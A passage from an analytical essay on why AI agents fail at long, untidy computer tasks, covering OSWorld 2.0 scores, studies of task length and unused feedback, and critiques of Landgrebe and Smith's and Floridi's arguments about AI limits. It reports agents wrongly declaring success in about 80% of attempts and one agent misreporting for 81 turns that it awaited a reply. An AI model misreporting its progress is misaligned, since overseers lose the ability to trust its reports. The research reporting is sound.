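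|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| **Medium** | – | 57.4% |
| **Hard** | – | 76.3% |

Agents failed badly at 44.4% of the tasks that people could do quickly. XLANG Lab argues that this doesn't match METR's findings, in which agents' success depended mainly on how long a task takes people. It also argues that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to general computer use.

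The 44.4% figure is probably based on only nine tasks. The percentages in the table fit a division into 9 easy, 61 medium and 38 hard tasks, 108 in total, which would make 44.4% four tasks out of nine. One or two different tasks could have changed the figure a lot. The share of hard tasks rises steadily with the time people need, as METR's results would suggest.

The individual cases are more convincing than the percentage. On a hotel booking page, an advertisement moves around the screen, and a person closes it without thinking. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks there, but the button has already moved. The agent understood the page but failed because it sees only a series of still pictures, a limitation unrelated to how long the task takes a person.

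### Scores since the launch

Newer models do better, although the published results are hard to compare. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of the results, notes that the August 2026 version of the benchmark changed both the tasks and the grading. Of the companies in the following table, Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark, and Meta and Anthropic tested their own models.

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Tested by |
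|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| **Muse Spark 1.3** | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |

Anthropic says it modified the tasks and grading for Claude Fable 5.1, so the last row can't be ranked against the others. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, averaging about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev adds that this run used an offline subset of the tasks.

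Excluding the last row, the share of tasks fully completed rose from about a fifth to nearly a third within a few months. Progress shows no sign of stalling here either, which again counts against the prediction drawn from Dreyfus and Mitchell. But developers now know what the benchmark contains and can train on similar tasks, as they can with ARC-AGI-3. The rise shows that companies can improve general models at long office work when they target it, but it is weaker evidence that the models would have improved without that effort.

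Even the agent with the best of these scores left more than half the tasks unfinished. Agents may do worse on open-ended work than on tidy work because it is longer, because it is untidier, or because it gives them less feedback. The evidence is strongest for length, and untidiness has a smaller effect of its own. The evidence for missing feedback is mixed, because agents often fail to use the feedback they get.

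### Length

In METR's study, the logarithm of the time people need to complete a task accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. That figure overstates the importance of length for ordinary work, because the tasks ranged from seconds to many hours and almost any model can do the shortest. Among tasks of more similar length, other differences would matter more.

Task length also explains much of the drop from the original OSWorld to the new one. Suppose an agent completes 80% of two-minute tasks, roughly the level of the leading models on the original benchmark. Suppose also that its success falls with length as in the earlier example, where tasks have to be five times shorter for 80% success than for 50%. It should then complete 50% of ten-minute tasks, 20% of 50-minute tasks and about 9% of two-and-a-half-hour tasks.

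The real results were close to this. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed more than 10% of those that take about two and a half hours. All of them failed every task longer than 163 minutes, which is worse than the curve predicts. The calculation takes its slope from software tasks and assumes every task is as long as the median, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation means openness isn't needed to explain the fall from over 80% to 20.6%, and METR's findings may carry over better than XLANG Lab suggests.

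Comparing different benchmarks can't fully separate the effect of task length from that of other differences. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, came closer by gradually lengthening the same kind of task. They either added necessary steps, such as extra filters in a database search, or joined several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

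Agents succeeded less often as tasks got longer, and a larger share of their failures came from poor planning and forgotten information. The number of steps they could handle depended heavily on the kind of task. A robot that reliably moved one coloured block could fail completely when it had to make three moves in a row, while agents on websites could cope with a similar number of steps. Longer tasks also had more sub-goals to track, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of length. A language model classified the failures, and people checked its classifications on only 40 attempts.

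Work can also be long without being varied. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 repetitive jobs, such as entering a stack of receipts into one expense report or marking a class's exam papers. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, did worse than people in every category. On the easier of two sets of tasks, it scored 83% for business jobs, where people scored 93%, and 54% for insurance claims, where people scored 87%.

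Wu and colleagues tried giving each receipt to a fresh agent, and it didn't help, so the agents weren't failing at these jobs only because they lost track over a long run. All the agents worked on the same form, so an entry in the wrong field could push a later one out of place, and any wrong amount made the total wrong. Longer jobs are harder here because later steps depend on earlier ones. A human demonstration of how to handle a few items did improve the results, which suggests that the agents also didn't understand the procedure well.

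In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, the decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model in the original test had some runs that went off course. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating themselves. Such mistakes can happen without a clever competitor or an unforeseen event.

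Allowing more steps doesn't necessarily help with long tasks. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of OSWorld 2.0 whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps, and in a later analysis of its 108 attempts, running short of steps or time was a substantial problem in only one. A larger input limit isn't a complete answer either, because an agent can have the whole record of its work available and still overlook the part it needs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs from the amount of text a model can read at once and from whether a system keeps information between sessions.

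### Untidiness

METR's comparison of tasks with the same predicted success is the best evidence that messiness matters apart from length. It doesn't separate the two perfectly, because messier tasks tended to be longer and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. The estimate therefore depends on METR having modeled the effect of length correctly. But messiness was still related to success after length was taken into account, which should not have happened if messiness made no difference.

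OSWorld 2.0 suggests which kinds of untidiness cause the trouble. Agents scored lowest where they had to find information that the instructions didn't mention, keep many items consistent, choose between conflicting records or respond to changes during the work. In one task, an agent was processing purchase orders when a message in the team's chat overrode an earlier rule, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to treat such messages as background and carry on with the old plan.

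These situations are only modestly open. They involve changes an office worker would expect, such as a revised budget, and nothing as strange as a chess game in which the rooks start moving like bishops. The agents could understand each message but often failed to connect it with a decision they had already made, so handling this kind of openness partly means keeping a plan up to date over a long task.

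### Missing feedback and unused feedback

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents had particular trouble when they couldn't easily check their work. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length involved guessing a hidden mathematical function, with a penalty or limit on trying out inputs. But the messiness score can't be used to tell how much of the gap comes from missing feedback, because it adds together 16 features. At least five concern how well an agent can judge its own success, while others include limited resources and hostile rivals.

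Agents also ignore available feedback. Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed attempts by groups of cooperating agents, looking for the first mistake that led to each failure and any evidence against it. That mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the failures, evidence against it appeared in the record before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents therefore left available evidence unused in about 63% of all the failures, while a complete lack of contrary evidence can account for at most 28%.

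One agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although the screen had shown it evidence of the error.

These figures have limits. They cover only failures, so we don't know how often successful agents also ignore contrary evidence. An AI model, Claude, did the classification, and the systems were teams of agents that may behave differently from a single current model. The OSWorld 2.0 results point the same way, however. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped too early or wrongly declared success in about 80% of their attempts. (GPT-5.5 made these judgements as well, including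 those about itself, and people then checked them.)

Feedback also matters during training, where it does become scarcer as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues found that developers learn less from a single pass or fail as the number of steps grows. If an agent makes 299 good decisions and one bad one, the final "fail" applies equally to all 300. AlphaZero also learned from one result per game, but it could play millions of games quickly. To get more feedback, many developers score the intermediate steps. Someone has to define progress, and if developers use the same definition for training and testing, a mistake in it will affect both.

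Unused feedback may be easier to deal with than missing feedback, because the information is already there. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that three measures would together have addressed most of the failures they studied: an independent checker that reads the unused evidence, a fixed statement of what the task requires, and regular comparison of the agent's beliefs with its actual surroundings. Returning the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures, because in most of the others the agent would have resumed the same faulty plan.

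## The argument that machines cannot master complex systems

An agent that overlooks evidence on its own screen may do better with a separate checker or more training, so its failures don't indicate a permanent limit. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most ambitious case for such a limit in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that a machine with human-level general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Human intelligence belongs to a complex system, and they think nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

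Under the rule of thumb, general AI would succeed on complex systems where narrow AI fails. Landgrebe and Smith think general AI will never exist, so machines could only handle complex systems partially and for limited purposes.

### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a logic system if people can write down equations that predict its behaviour. Engineered machines are logic systems, and a few natural systems come close, such as the solar system when only gravity matters. A system is complex if it has at least one of seven further properties. The following table is based on the summary by the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, with examples chosen for illustration.

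| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary** | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part or interaction appear | An economy in which new trades replace old ones |
| **Element-dependent interactions** | Different kinds of part have different roles, which can change | A cell, where a molecule's mass and speed don't determine what it does |
| **Overlay of forces** | The basic physical forces all act together | A star, which gravity squeezes while the other forces produce its heat and light |
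| **Non-ergodic** | The average over many cases differs from what a single case goes through over time | A gamble in which average wealth grows but nearly every player loses |
| **Driven** | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | A hurricane, which draws heat from a warm sea |
| **Context-dependent** | The line between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting | A body, which turns food into part of itself |
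| **Chaotic** | Small differences at the start lead to large ones later | A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another |

Landgrebe and Smith give a nuclear reactor as an example of a logic system that becomes a complex one when it gets out of control. The reactor's parts stay the same, but the operators can no longer keep it within the range that their equations cover. Whether something is a logic system therefore depends partly on human control.

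The reactor is harder to classify than this suggests. Its cooling water normally flows turbulently, and Landgrebe and Smith count turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems, so even a well-run reactor contains one. Engineers can operate the reactor safely because they need to know its temperature and power, not the path of every swirl in the water.

The rule that one property is enough also makes a double pendulum complex, although its equations fit on a few lines. In their more recent essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems include all organisms and all of inanimate nature. Learned weather models and AlphaFold 2 already make useful predictions about such systems. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models are possible, so this doesn't refute them, but it does mean their boundary doesn't separate the systems AI can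 predict from those it can't. Jonathan Simon takes the argument to be about systems with all seven properties, which he calls "fully complex". That version is more plausible, because a single property is not always an obstacle.

### The steps of the argument

In slightly simplified form, the book's main argument has five premises:

1. A general AI would have to be at least as intelligent as people, or cope about as well as they do with the problems of the human world.
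2. The only way to engineer such an AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. This requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
4. No adequate model of this kind is possible for a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Another argument that nobody can engineer a general AI concerns the environment it would have to operate in. The argument holds that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and each other, so a general AI would have to as well, but it would lack adequate models of them. Jonathan Simon explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) that an adequate model, in this sense, is one whose predictions people can rely on for the purpose at hand.

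Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine. They say mathematics rules out general AI, just as it rules out a program that can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Faster computers would not help, they argue, because the model is missing. They think the necessary mathematics would be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman as having thought such an advance impossible.

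Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that the mind is anything more than physical. A critic might therefore argue that a universal quantum computer could simulate the brain, because physical laws govern the brain and such a computer could simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the claim about quantum computers is a conjecture. Even if it is true, the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They give a similar reply to the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it, and it assumes that the function stays the same.

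These replies show that neither result provides a way to build a general AI. But being unable to measure 10²⁶ particles is a practical obstacle, not a mathematical contradiction. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) distinguishes having no known method for modelling complex systems from there being no possible method. The proof that no general method can tell whether a program will stop establishes the stronger claim, because it derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a method exists. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, and he regards its references to famous physicists as an appeal to authority.

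Landgrebe and Smith reply that the limit probably comes from human biology. In their view, people's mathematical abilities only let them describe regularities, and complex systems behave irregularly. This may be true, but it is a claim about what people can discover, so it can't be as certain as a mathematical proof. Irregular events can also have regular features. Nobody can predict the next toss of a coin, for example, but it is easy to predict roughly how many heads a thousand tosses will produce.

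### Non-ergodic systems and learning from data

The 2026 essay relies mainly on non-ergodicity, and illustrates it with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money either grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. The average growth is 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss together leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round. If many people start with £100 and play 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky players raise the expected average to about £13,000, but someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has only 52p.

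Landgrebe and Smith connect this with machine learning. Training reduces a program's average error on past examples, but that error reliably predicts its future error only if future cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future distribution will always differ from the past one, and good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

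The gamble doesn't support this conclusion. Although it is non-ergodic, a few lines of mathematics describe it completely. A program trained on the records of 10,000 players could also predict the range of results for the next 10,000, because the odds stay the same. Non-ergodicity is therefore different from distribution shift. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so non-ergodicity alone can't make those systems impossible to model.

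Distribution shift is a real problem, but it varies in degree, and further training can restore much of the lost performance, as it did for ECMWF's learned weather model. A program can also work without a guarantee that the future will resemble its training data. People have no such guarantee about their own experience, and they often manage well enough.

### Whether engineers need a model of the brain

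The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who observed that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. Rapaport also compares the argument to claiming that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though rockets can get there. Most AI researchers want a machine that can do what intelligent people do, and it may work very differently from a brain.

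Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody understands how a parrot looking for food deals with an unfamiliar situation without trial and error, so nobody knows how to reproduce this ability, even approximately. Research on a roundworm gives them some support. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), researchers had mapped all the connections between the worm's 302 neurons but still couldn't model its behaviour.

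This reply assumes that people must understand an ability before they can build a machine that has it. The engineers who built AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had no model of how a human player's brain chooses moves. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo outperforms people, and attribute its success to the fixed rules and confined setting of Go. Those conditions may explain why the training worked, but it still worked without a model of the brain. It is uncertain how far this approach can go in open systems.

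Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds much of the book convincing but objects that people can build systems they cannot model. His example is a program that rewrites itself while running. An ordinary computer can run such programs, even though no general mathematical method can predict what every one of them will do.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers can build an artefact to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But they come close to conceding that measurement can sometimes be enough. They say that engineers' tests needn't be mathematical, and that no mathematical model exists for how friction slows a car's tyres. Manufacturers can instead measure the stopping distance on wet and dry roads. If measurements are enough for tyres, we should ask whether people can test an AI system thoroughly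 enough. Such testing may be extremely difficult in open surroundings, but whether it can be done is a different question from whether anyone can write down equations for the brain.

Schulz and Hastings object in *What Is a Machine?* that the argument covers only models trained on data and run on digital computers. They think other ways to create an artificial intelligence are conceivable, including artefacts that can evolve. Landgrebe and Smith reply that engineers design every machine from a model with a fixed set of possible states, so no machine, including any not yet invented, can evolve as organisms do.

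This reply risks making the conclusion true by definition. If someone built an artefact that evolved new kinds of parts, Landgrebe and Smith could say it was no longer a machine. Jonathan Simon mentions neural organoids as a borderline case. These are assemblies of living nerve cells that people can program to some extent. Landgrebe and Smith themselves remark that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children. Parents don't need a model of the brain, so the impossibility can only apply to engineering and depends on how broadly we define that word.

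### Whether useful prediction has to be complete

Rapaport's main objection is that an approximation may be enough. He quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, so he thinks it makes more sense to compare how many serious accidents human drivers and self-driving cars have. Waymo's low crash rates in selected cities are evidence of this kind.

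Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument doesn't require a model to be perfect, only good enough for its purpose, and that complex systems don't allow even this. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. But a partial forecast of a hurricane's path still gives a city time to evacuate, so a partial model can be good enough for its purpose. To show that partial models of intelligence are inadequate, they would have to name a task and explain why it needs more accuracy than any model could provide.

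They do give one general reason, which is that the results of an approximate model will deviate exponentially from reality. This is a serious problem for a single long forecast, but much less so for a machine that can keep observing. Suppose a car's position error starts at 1 centimetre and doubles every second. After ten seconds without correction, it exceeds 10 metres. If the car checks its position every second and brings the error back to 1 centimetre, the error never exceeds 2 centimetres. The car can manage with a poor long-range model because it relies on the model for only one second at a time. Frequent correction doesn't help with every decision, because some, such as building a factory, can't be quickly reversed.

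Jonathan Simon objects that it is unclear what coping with a complex system means. People can't predict exactly where a hurricane will go or when the stock market will crash. If coping requires an adequate model, people can't cope either. But if people cope with the help of rough models and computer forecasts, a machine might also manage with rough models.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the coping argument is flawed as he states it, but they say it isn't their argument. They think the mistake is to treat the brain as a computer that copes by modelling its surroundings. Yet in 2026 they still define intelligence partly by the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If people do this without adequate models, the lack of such models can't by itself explain why machines would fail. The further reason Landgrebe and Smith offer is that a brain is a complex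 system while a computer is a logic system.

Jonathan Simon questions this contrast too. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, and he thinks the patterns inside such simulations may have all seven properties. Neural networks show some of them during training. For example, a network can get stuck in a mediocre solution, and small differences may determine which solution it settles into. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system can imitate some of a complex system's output without becoming complex itself. This reply is fair if the aim is to copy every feature of the original, but a machine whose output is good enough for the job doesn't need to be complex in their sense.

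Another objection draws on Jonathan Simon's point that predicting exactly where a hurricane will land is much harder than simulating a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Making a digital copy of a particular person may require the first kind of accuracy, while building a general AI might require only the second. A new AI could be intelligent without matching anyone's thoughts, just as two intelligent people can think differently.

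Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't be a predictive model of an open environment. This is true, but a human brain isn't one either. If the simulation received similar information and could act on it, it should cope about as well as the person did, which would be enough for general AI by the book's definition. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody could make the simulation, not on its inability to predict the world.

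### What would show that ChatGPT isn't narrow

Landgrebe and Smith classify ChatGPT as narrow AI. They say that general AI has to respond to novel situations, whereas ChatGPT can only respond to prompts related to its training material, which is enormous but finite. They compare ChatGPT to translation programs, which handle many languages and subjects but are still narrow. They also call ChatGPT complicated rather than complex, despite its billions of parameters.

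Like Goertzel's "closed-scope", this criterion concerns novelty rather than the number of tasks. Landgrebe and Smith add that when the training material doesn't cover a subject well, language models may make things up, including valleys in Switzerland. Such mistakes are evidence of a weakness, but they don't show that a model fails in every unfamiliar situation.

The claim needs a way to decide in advance what counts as novel. If a chatbot solves a new kind of problem and critics conclude that its training material must have contained something similar, no success could ever count against the claim. A fair test would have to use new, secret problems and specify beforehand which kinds of similarity matter.

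Landgrebe and Smith propose similar tests, with constantly renewed, non-ergodic data that developers can't see during training or optimise for, and they predict that machines will fail. They think reasoning models' failures on the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* already show this. However, those results come from early 2025 and may partly reflect small errors adding up. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have also risen quickly since then, although Landgrebe and Smith could object that its games are too alike to be non-ergodic.

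They are confident that developers would eventually optimise for any test of whether a system stays reliable under lasting change. This creates a tension in their proposal because, if they are right, even a machine that had this ability could never pass a test that they accept as lasting evidence. A series of new tests, each used only once, would partly avoid this problem. Repeated success on them would be good evidence that the machine isn't narrow, though not proof that it would cope with everything.

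Landgrebe and Smith have better grounds for doubting existing benchmarks. Leading AI systems scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether they can fix problems in real software. OpenAI then audited 138 tasks that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce published solutions from memory. Memorised answers raise scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version that includes private code, when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its greater difficulty explains some of the gap, and that a flawed test can't show that an ability is absent.

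### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a separate argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an organism finds in its surroundings. For example, someone can use a screwdriver to open a tin of paint, wedge a door or support a seedling. Nobody can list all its possible uses, because they depend on what people want to do and what else is available, and both keep changing.

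Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm only works within possibilities its design has fixed, so it can't discover new affordances the way organisms can. They connect this ability with having goals of one's own. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things in its surroundings can be useful or dangerous to it. An AI system, by contrast, gets its goals from people.

One reply is that a system can find a use that nobody has listed, because its designers can fix the form of its outputs without thinking of everything those outputs can express. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters. A program that can output any of them can describe any use that someone could explain in a short English sentence. A robot that represents a screwdriver as a thin, stiff rod might work out that the tool can hold a gate shut, even if its designers only thought of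 screws.

Roli and colleagues could answer that being able to express a use is different from recognising that it would be helpful. A machine can't search through 10¹⁴³ strings, so it needs some way to identify which features of an object matter. This is a real difficulty, but researchers could test it by giving people and robots the same unfamiliar task and a collection of ordinary objects, then comparing how often each group finds a use the researchers hadn't anticipated.

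The point about goals is a better argument that machines don't choose their own purposes than that they can't improvise. A farm worker told to keep a gate shut didn't choose that goal, but she can still notice that a screwdriver would hold it shut. If a robot could do the same, it would have found a new affordance without needing to keep itself alive.

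## Whether wider scope must cost reliability

Someone who thinks a machine could find new uses for a screwdriver may still doubt that it can be guaranteed never to choose a dangerous use. This doubt suggests a weaker boundary than the one Landgrebe and Smith defend. General AI might handle complex systems, but only narrow AI could be guaranteed to work reliably.

### The certainty–scope conjecture

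Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, turns this idea into an inequality. He defines the certainty of an AI system M as

C(M) = 1 − (the highest probability of error on any single input)

A specification gives the correct output for every input, and any other output is an error. Certainty is one minus the system's highest chance of error on any single input. If a system has a 1% chance of error on most questions but a 30% chance on one, its certainty is 0.7.

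The system's scope is

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

where I is the set of inputs it accepts, O is the set of outputs it can produce, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. The conjecture is that there is a constant k, the same for every system, such that every "sufficiently expressive" AI system satisfies

C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

(One version of the article prints 1 − C × S ≥ k instead, but the corollaries match the form given here. Floridi thanks a reader for pointing out mistakes in an earlier formulation.)

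Suppose k were 100. A system that never errs has a certainty of 1, so its scope could be at most 100 bits. Perfect certainty therefore requires a narrow domain, which is the first corollary. The second is that any system with a scope above k must sometimes err. A system with a scope of 400 bits could have a certainty of at most 0.25, so however it was trained or engineered, it would be wrong at least 75% of the time on some input.

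Floridi's examples of systems with high certainty and low scope are a calculator for single-digit arithmetic and Coq, a proof assistant that checks proofs people write in it. His example of the reverse is GPT-4, which accepts a vast range of prompts but sometimes makes mistakes. He presents the inequality as unproven and suspects it is an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

### Whether the definitions measure scope

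Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of breadth. With an alphabet of 256 symbols, there are more than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of up to 100,000 characters, but a short program, perhaps a few hundred bits long, can list them all, because it needs only the alphabet, the maximum length and a loop. By this measure, a chatbot that accepts and produces any of these texts would have a small scope.

A device with one button that always prints the same random string of 10,000 bits probably has a scope close to 10,000 bits, far more than the chatbot's, because no short program produces that string. A defender of the definition could count only meaningful texts, which would increase the chatbot's scope because a program that lists those texts would need a dictionary and a great deal of knowledge. But chatbots also accept nonsense, and the one-button device would still count as having a wide scope.

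The size of k is another problem. Floridi expects it to be small, and the corrected statement of the conjecture puts it between 0 and 1. But scope is measured in bits, and even the calculator's inputs and outputs presumably take more than one bit to describe, so a flawless calculator would break the conjecture it is meant to illustrate. Floridi says the words "sufficiently expressive" exclude trivial devices, which may rule out the calculator but not Coq.

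Floridi is interested in provable correctness, but his formula for certainty only measures whether a system errs. A flawless program has a certainty of 1 even if nobody can prove that it is flawless.

### A disproof of the formula

Immediato argues in *No Universal Hyperbola*, posted in December 2025, that the inequality is false. Kolmogorov complexity has two standard versions, and the conjecture doesn't specify which one it uses, so Immediato deals with each separately.

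In the prefix version, no valid program can be the beginning of another. An empty program would be the beginning of every other program, so it isn't valid, and every valid program has at least one bit. The inputs and outputs each have a complexity of at least 1 bit, so the scope is at least 2. But if a system's certainty is at least ½, the conjecture limits its scope to 2k, which is less than 2. This would mean that no system could be right even half the time on its worst input, yet a working calculator is right on every input.

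The plain version allows an empty program, so this argument doesn't apply. Here Immediato constructs a counterexample, which in simplified form has five steps:

1. Choose any finite set of inputs.
2. Choose a finite set of outputs with a complexity greater than k. Such a set always exists, because there are infinitely many finite sets but fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits.
3. Decide which output is correct for each input.
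4. Build a machine that gives exactly these outputs. This is possible because a finite table can hold all the answers.
5. The machine never errs, so its certainty is 1. Its scope is greater than k, so certainty times scope is too.

The one-button device is a machine of this kind. The construction works for any k, so the conjecture fails however large k is. It also works for any measure of accuracy that gives a flawless machine a score of 1, so the conjecture would still fail if average accuracy replaced worst-case accuracy.

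Floridi doesn't appear to have published a reply. He could say that a table of answers isn't the sort of AI system he meant, since he never defines "sufficiently expressive" precisely. Immediato anticipates this and argues that any definition excluding such finite machines would also exclude the cases that motivated the conjecture. The disproof is a single-author preprint, but its argument is short and easy to check, and it refutes the formula as stated.

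The counterexample does not refute the informal idea that wider scope costs reliability. Someone can only fill in a table of answers if they already know every answer, and people mostly want AI for questions whose answers they don't know. *Epistemic Trade-Off* (Immediato, 2025) had called the idea compelling but the formula unusable, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. It also claimed that nobody could prove or disprove the inequality, but Immediato disproved it five months later. The counterexample only requires that a sufficiently complex set exists, so nobody has to calculate its exact complexity.

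Immediato's other early objection is harder to answer with a better formula. An AI system's reliability depends partly on the people and equipment around it. A medical program whose suggestions a doctor checks may cause fewer mistakes than a more accurate one that nobody checks.

### Worst-case and average error

If a system always gives the same output for the same input, its probability of error on each input is either 0 or 1, and so is its certainty. A program that gets one of a million possible questions wrong has a certainty of 0, the same as a program that gets them all wrong, although their average accuracies are 99.9999% and 0%.

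Worst-case performance matters most when someone can look for a system's weaknesses. KataGo beats professional Go players but loses to adversaries trained against it. Average performance is more informative when nobody chooses inputs to make the system fail, as in weather forecasting. KataGo and learned weather models are both narrow, but neither has a worst-case guarantee, so narrow scope alone does not guarantee reliability in the worst case.

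Scope and average reliability can also increase together. Between early 2025 and late 2026, general models took on a wider range of work and became more reliable at an old task, choosing legal moves in chess. This contradicts the loose idea that a system must become less reliable as it becomes more general, but it doesn't contradict Floridi's claim, which is about the worst case.

One of the theories that Floridi cites in support of his conjecture gives a different picture of the cost of breadth. In "probably approximately correct" learning, a program looks for a rule that fits its training examples. If it has H possible rules to choose from and one of them is correct, the number of examples it needs is at most about

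m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the largest acceptable average error and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Suppose both are 1%. With 2²⁰ rules, about a million, the program needs about 1,850 examples. With 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, it needs about 3,230. A million times as many possibilities thus requires less than twice as much data, and the average error can be as low as before. This assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the cases met in use, which is often untrue in an open system.

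Floridi also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats all others across every conceivable task. But most conceivable tasks have no pattern, and nobody needs a machine to do them. A method can do well on a wide range of real tasks while doing badly on the patternless ones.

### What a proof of correctness requires

Engineers can prove that a program is correct only if they can state exactly what counts as correct. The conjecture rests on this sound observation, but the observation isn't mainly about scope. A file compressor accepts inputs as varied as photographs, prose and video, yet a programmer could prove that unpacking a compressed file always restores the original, because the task can be specified in a single sentence. A program that only writes letters of condolence is very narrow, but nobody can prove its letters correct because there is no specification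 of the right letter.

Coq also covers a wide range of subjects. The same checker can verify proofs about prime numbers, electronic circuits or other software, as long as someone has written the statements in its formal language. It resembles the planners of the 1980s in this respect.

This requirement is harder to meet for general AI, because it handles tasks its makers didn't anticipate, and they can't write a full specification for those. But they can specify a limited property of the whole system, such as never sending an email without a person's approval, and try to prove that the system has it.

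Computer science does set limits on such proofs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) examines whether a checking procedure could always tell, from a program's description, that the program will never switch from its owner's goal to a different one. No procedure can do this correctly for every program over an unlimited future. A program could follow its owner's goal while running a calculation in the background, and switch goals only if the calculation finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given calculation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Combining several checkers doesn't help, because a single program could do the work of them all.

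This limit doesn't separate narrow from general AI, since the programs in the theorem only choose between two actions. A checker can still verify any particular program for a fixed number of steps by simulating it, at least when the program's surroundings are fixed and known. Engineers also don't need a method that works for every possible program, because they can build a program that is easy to check.

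Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related limit for systems that may decline to answer. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They show that a system that is both accurate and trusted can't match human reasoning on every task. A simplified example is a program that asks the system whether the program itself will ever stop, then does the opposite of what the system predicts. If the system declines to answer, the program runs forever. An accurate system has to decline, since either answer would be false. A person who trusts the system can therefore correctly conclude that the program will never stop.

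The example is contrived, and a person would have the same difficulty with a program that did the opposite of whatever they predicted. The ability to decline matters more in practice, because it lets a system with a wide scope avoid errors by answering fewer questions. Floridi suggests reporting both how many situations a system covers and how confident people can be in its answers. A chatbot that answers 70% of medical questions and is almost never wrong may be more useful than one that answers them all and is wrong 5% of the time.

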